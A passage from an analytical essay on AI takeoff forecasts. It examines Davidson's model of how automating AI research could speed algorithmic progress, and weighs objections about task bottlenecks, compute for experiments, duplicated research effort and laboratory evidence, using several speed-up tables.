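| 75% | 64 times | 12 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 63 times | 10 times |

These speed-ups are upper limits, and actual ones are smaller because AI's output is finite. A tighter bottleneck reduces the speed-up most in the middle of the interval between 20% and 100% automation. At 20% the speed-up is modest however tight the bottleneck is, and at 100% the bottleneck disappears because people have nothing left to do. Nobody seems to have published a run that changes only the tightness of the bottleneck. The critic changed it together with two other settings, so that result doesn't show how many years the bottleneck adds by itself.

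Economic history gives some support to the idea that output depends on the slowest tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their machines kept improving, 87% of private-business productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. If AI research is similar, making AI better at the tasks it already does will help much less than making it able to do new ones. The objections from reliability and missing methods concern which tasks AI can take over, so they matter a great deal inside laboratories.

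But AI can shorten the interval even if a bottleneck remains. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accepts that in models like Davidson's the task with the slowest productivity growth sets the long-run growth rate, but argues that partial automation can still raise growth for a time. A temporary boost may be enough here, because AI has to cross only about 4 orders of magnitude.

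### Computing power for experiments

Automating every research task would remove the human bottleneck, but laboratories would still need chips to test their ideas. Critics press this limit hardest.

Davidson estimates that once AI can do all the work of a software researcher, doubling the efficiency of algorithms might take about 4 million researcher-years. By then, a developer could run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the computing power that trained them. Counting labor alone, the doubling would take weeks. Davidson notes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that experiments become a constraint at around this speed, and that his simulation leaves this constraint out. But he also writes that the model reserves a fixed share of research tasks for physical compute, so it isn't clear whether the simulation omits the constraint entirely.

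Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes up the objection. Informally, the objection is that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. They can plan the experiments better, but only up to a point, and new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would eventually slow down however many AI researchers there were.

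The economists' version treats thinking and computing power as the two inputs to research, and uses the same kind of substitution parameter. Economists' estimates of the parameter for labour and machinery in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. For American manufacturing, one estimate corresponds to about −0.4. If that figure applied to AI research, and the two inputs mattered equally, unlimited thinking would make progress only about 6 times as fast as today.

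The next table applies the formula to different amounts of thinking while computing power stays fixed.

| Thinking, compared with today | Speed at ρ = −0.5 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 4.0 | 20 | 316 |
| unlimited | 4 | 32 | no ceiling |

Davidson thinks the true value is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He rejects the lower estimates partly because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by a factor of about 2, whereas automated research would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests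 that AI researchers could reorganise this way in days or weeks.

Davidson's most important reply is that laboratories need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A critic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that efficiency gains don't increase the number of those. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

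This is a good argument, but evidence from the past decade doesn't isolate the effect. Laboratories also hired many more researchers and bought many more chips, which could have hidden a growing shortage of large experiments. The scaling results of Gundlach and colleagues also support the critics. If the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, researchers who test ideas only at small scale will undervalue some of the best ones.

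Davidson also argues that the low estimates imply implausibly low ceilings on the speed-up. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every layer of the software. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own judgement, and admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

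He estimates a 10 to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. The wide range seems right, and it leaves room for the objection to be mostly correct. Both sides already accept some bottleneck but disagree about how tight it is. A commenter on an Epoch AI essay writes that experiments will obviously be a constraint, and that the forecasts AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model are built around that assumption.

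Davidson's ceilings also depend on the share of research that is computing. At ρ = −0.5, reducing that share from half to a tenth raises the ceiling from 4 times to 100 times. Davidson assumes half throughout and calls this setting less important.

### From a ceiling to an interval

The Forethought question assumes fixed hardware, but the supply of chips keeps growing during Davidson's interval. In his best-guess scenario, spending on chips and FLOP per dollar each double about every three years, so the world's computing power roughly quadruples in that time. If experiments receive a constant share of that computing power, a ceiling of 4 times today's pace rises to 16 times after three years.

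In the simple 8-year crossing, software contributes 0.14 of the 0.5 OOMs gained each year. To estimate roughly how the ceilings affect the interval, suppose AI speeds up only software research and the laboratories work at the ceiling for the whole crossing.

| Ceiling on software progress | Pace (OOMs a year) | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| no speed-up | 0.5 | 8 |
| 2 times | 0.64 | 6.3 |
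| 4 times | 0.92 | 4.3 |
| 32 times | 4.8 | 0.8 |

The last three rows are optimistic because AI would take time to reach the ceiling and ideas would get harder to find. Even so, a ceiling of 4 allows an interval of several years but rules out one of a few months. The experiment objection therefore applies most strongly to the short end of Davidson's distribution, while the median depends more on how early AI starts to help with research.

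Developers also have to divide their chips. A laboratory that gives a bigger share to its largest training run has fewer chips left for experiments, so it can't maximize both the growth of its training runs and the speed of its research.

### More researchers and faster researchers

The 2023 review report that argued for later dates also noted that when more people work on the same problem, some of them duplicate each other's work. The model allows for this by raising research effort to a power, which is 0.7 by default. Doubling the number of researchers then increases useful research by 62%. With a power of 0.1, the increase would be only 7%.

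The review report argued for a much harsher penalty than the default. It cited Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 estimates for machine learning, which range from 0.02 to 0.13, and argued that waste would be especially bad in AI because inexperienced investors, rival companies and rival countries would all pay for the same work. Its harsher penalty delayed full automation in the model from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who lowered the value from 0.7 to 0.1 with other settings found delays of 2 and 3 years. He also doubted that AI would be unusually wasteful, since many industries have secretive competitors and ill-informed investors.

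Even the smaller delays may be too large, because the review report changed the duplication penalty and held everything else fixed. Davidson shows in an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* that past progress determines only the product of this penalty and the returns to research. If researchers have been wasting more effort than he assumed, the rest of their effort must have been more productive. Changing both numbers together leaves the long-run forecast almost the same, but it still makes takeoff somewhat slower because algorithms and chips respond later when research effort suddenly increases.

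The commenter's other reply was that making researchers faster avoids the duplicated work that comes from adding more of them. If AI takes over coding, and coding is half of the research cycle, the same people go through the cycle twice as fast. Davidson uses this idea to estimate the advantage of AI that thinks quickly. One AI that does a thousand years of thinking in a year avoids the duplication of a thousand people working side by side. This makes it 10 times as productive as they are with a power of two-thirds, and about 500 times as productive with a power of 0.1. A harsh penalty for duplication is therefore an argument for very fast AI researchers over large numbers of them, as long as the fast ones don't spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

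The delays of 2 to 5 years are all delays to full automation. The penalty also slows the human research that leads up to the 20% milestone, so only part of each delay lengthens the interval.

### Evidence from the laboratories

Laboratories can more easily measure what share of their research AI does than how much faster the research goes. The formula can be used to estimate the second from the first. If a company finds that AI can do a quarter of its research tasks, the maximum speed-up is 2.4 times at Davidson's setting of −0.5, 1.7 times at −1.25 and 1.3 times if AI only saves time. The actual speed-up is lower if people still check the AI's work. The company might well see no lasting doubling of its pace, and that result would fit Davidson's model and a more sceptical one equally well.

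The settings are easier to tell apart once AI does half of the tasks, when the ceilings on the speed-up are 8, 3.5 and 2 times. If a company had automated half of its research and was still less than twice as fast, that would be good evidence for a tight bottleneck, provided AI did those tasks without help. OpenAI's reported gains on its own research tasks don't settle this, because they measure what AI can complete and not how quickly the company's algorithms improve. If Naam is right that OpenAI's 80% time horizon has grown slowly, the share of tasks AI can do unattended may also be growing slowly, and most of the speed-up is still to come.

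Automation can also speed up AI research without the speed-up sustaining itself. Suppose 1,000 automated researchers running on a fixed set of chips take a year to match all the research done so far. Davidson assumes that this doubles the efficiency of algorithms 1.25 times, so the same chips can now run about 2,400 researchers. Doubling total research again takes twice as much work, but the larger group finishes it in about 10 months, so progress accelerates. If efficiency doubled only 0.8 times, the next doubling of research would take about 14 months, and progress would slow until new chips arrived. Davidson's simulations cover 0.8 to 5 efficiency doublings per doubling of research, and he expects the number to fall as algorithms approach their limits.

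Data could reduce the speed-up sooner. Another commenter on the Epoch AI essay expects developers to have spent tens of billions of dollars on training environments by the time AI can automate their research. The easiest improvements would already have been made, so past rates of progress would overstate what AI researchers could achieve on the same chips.
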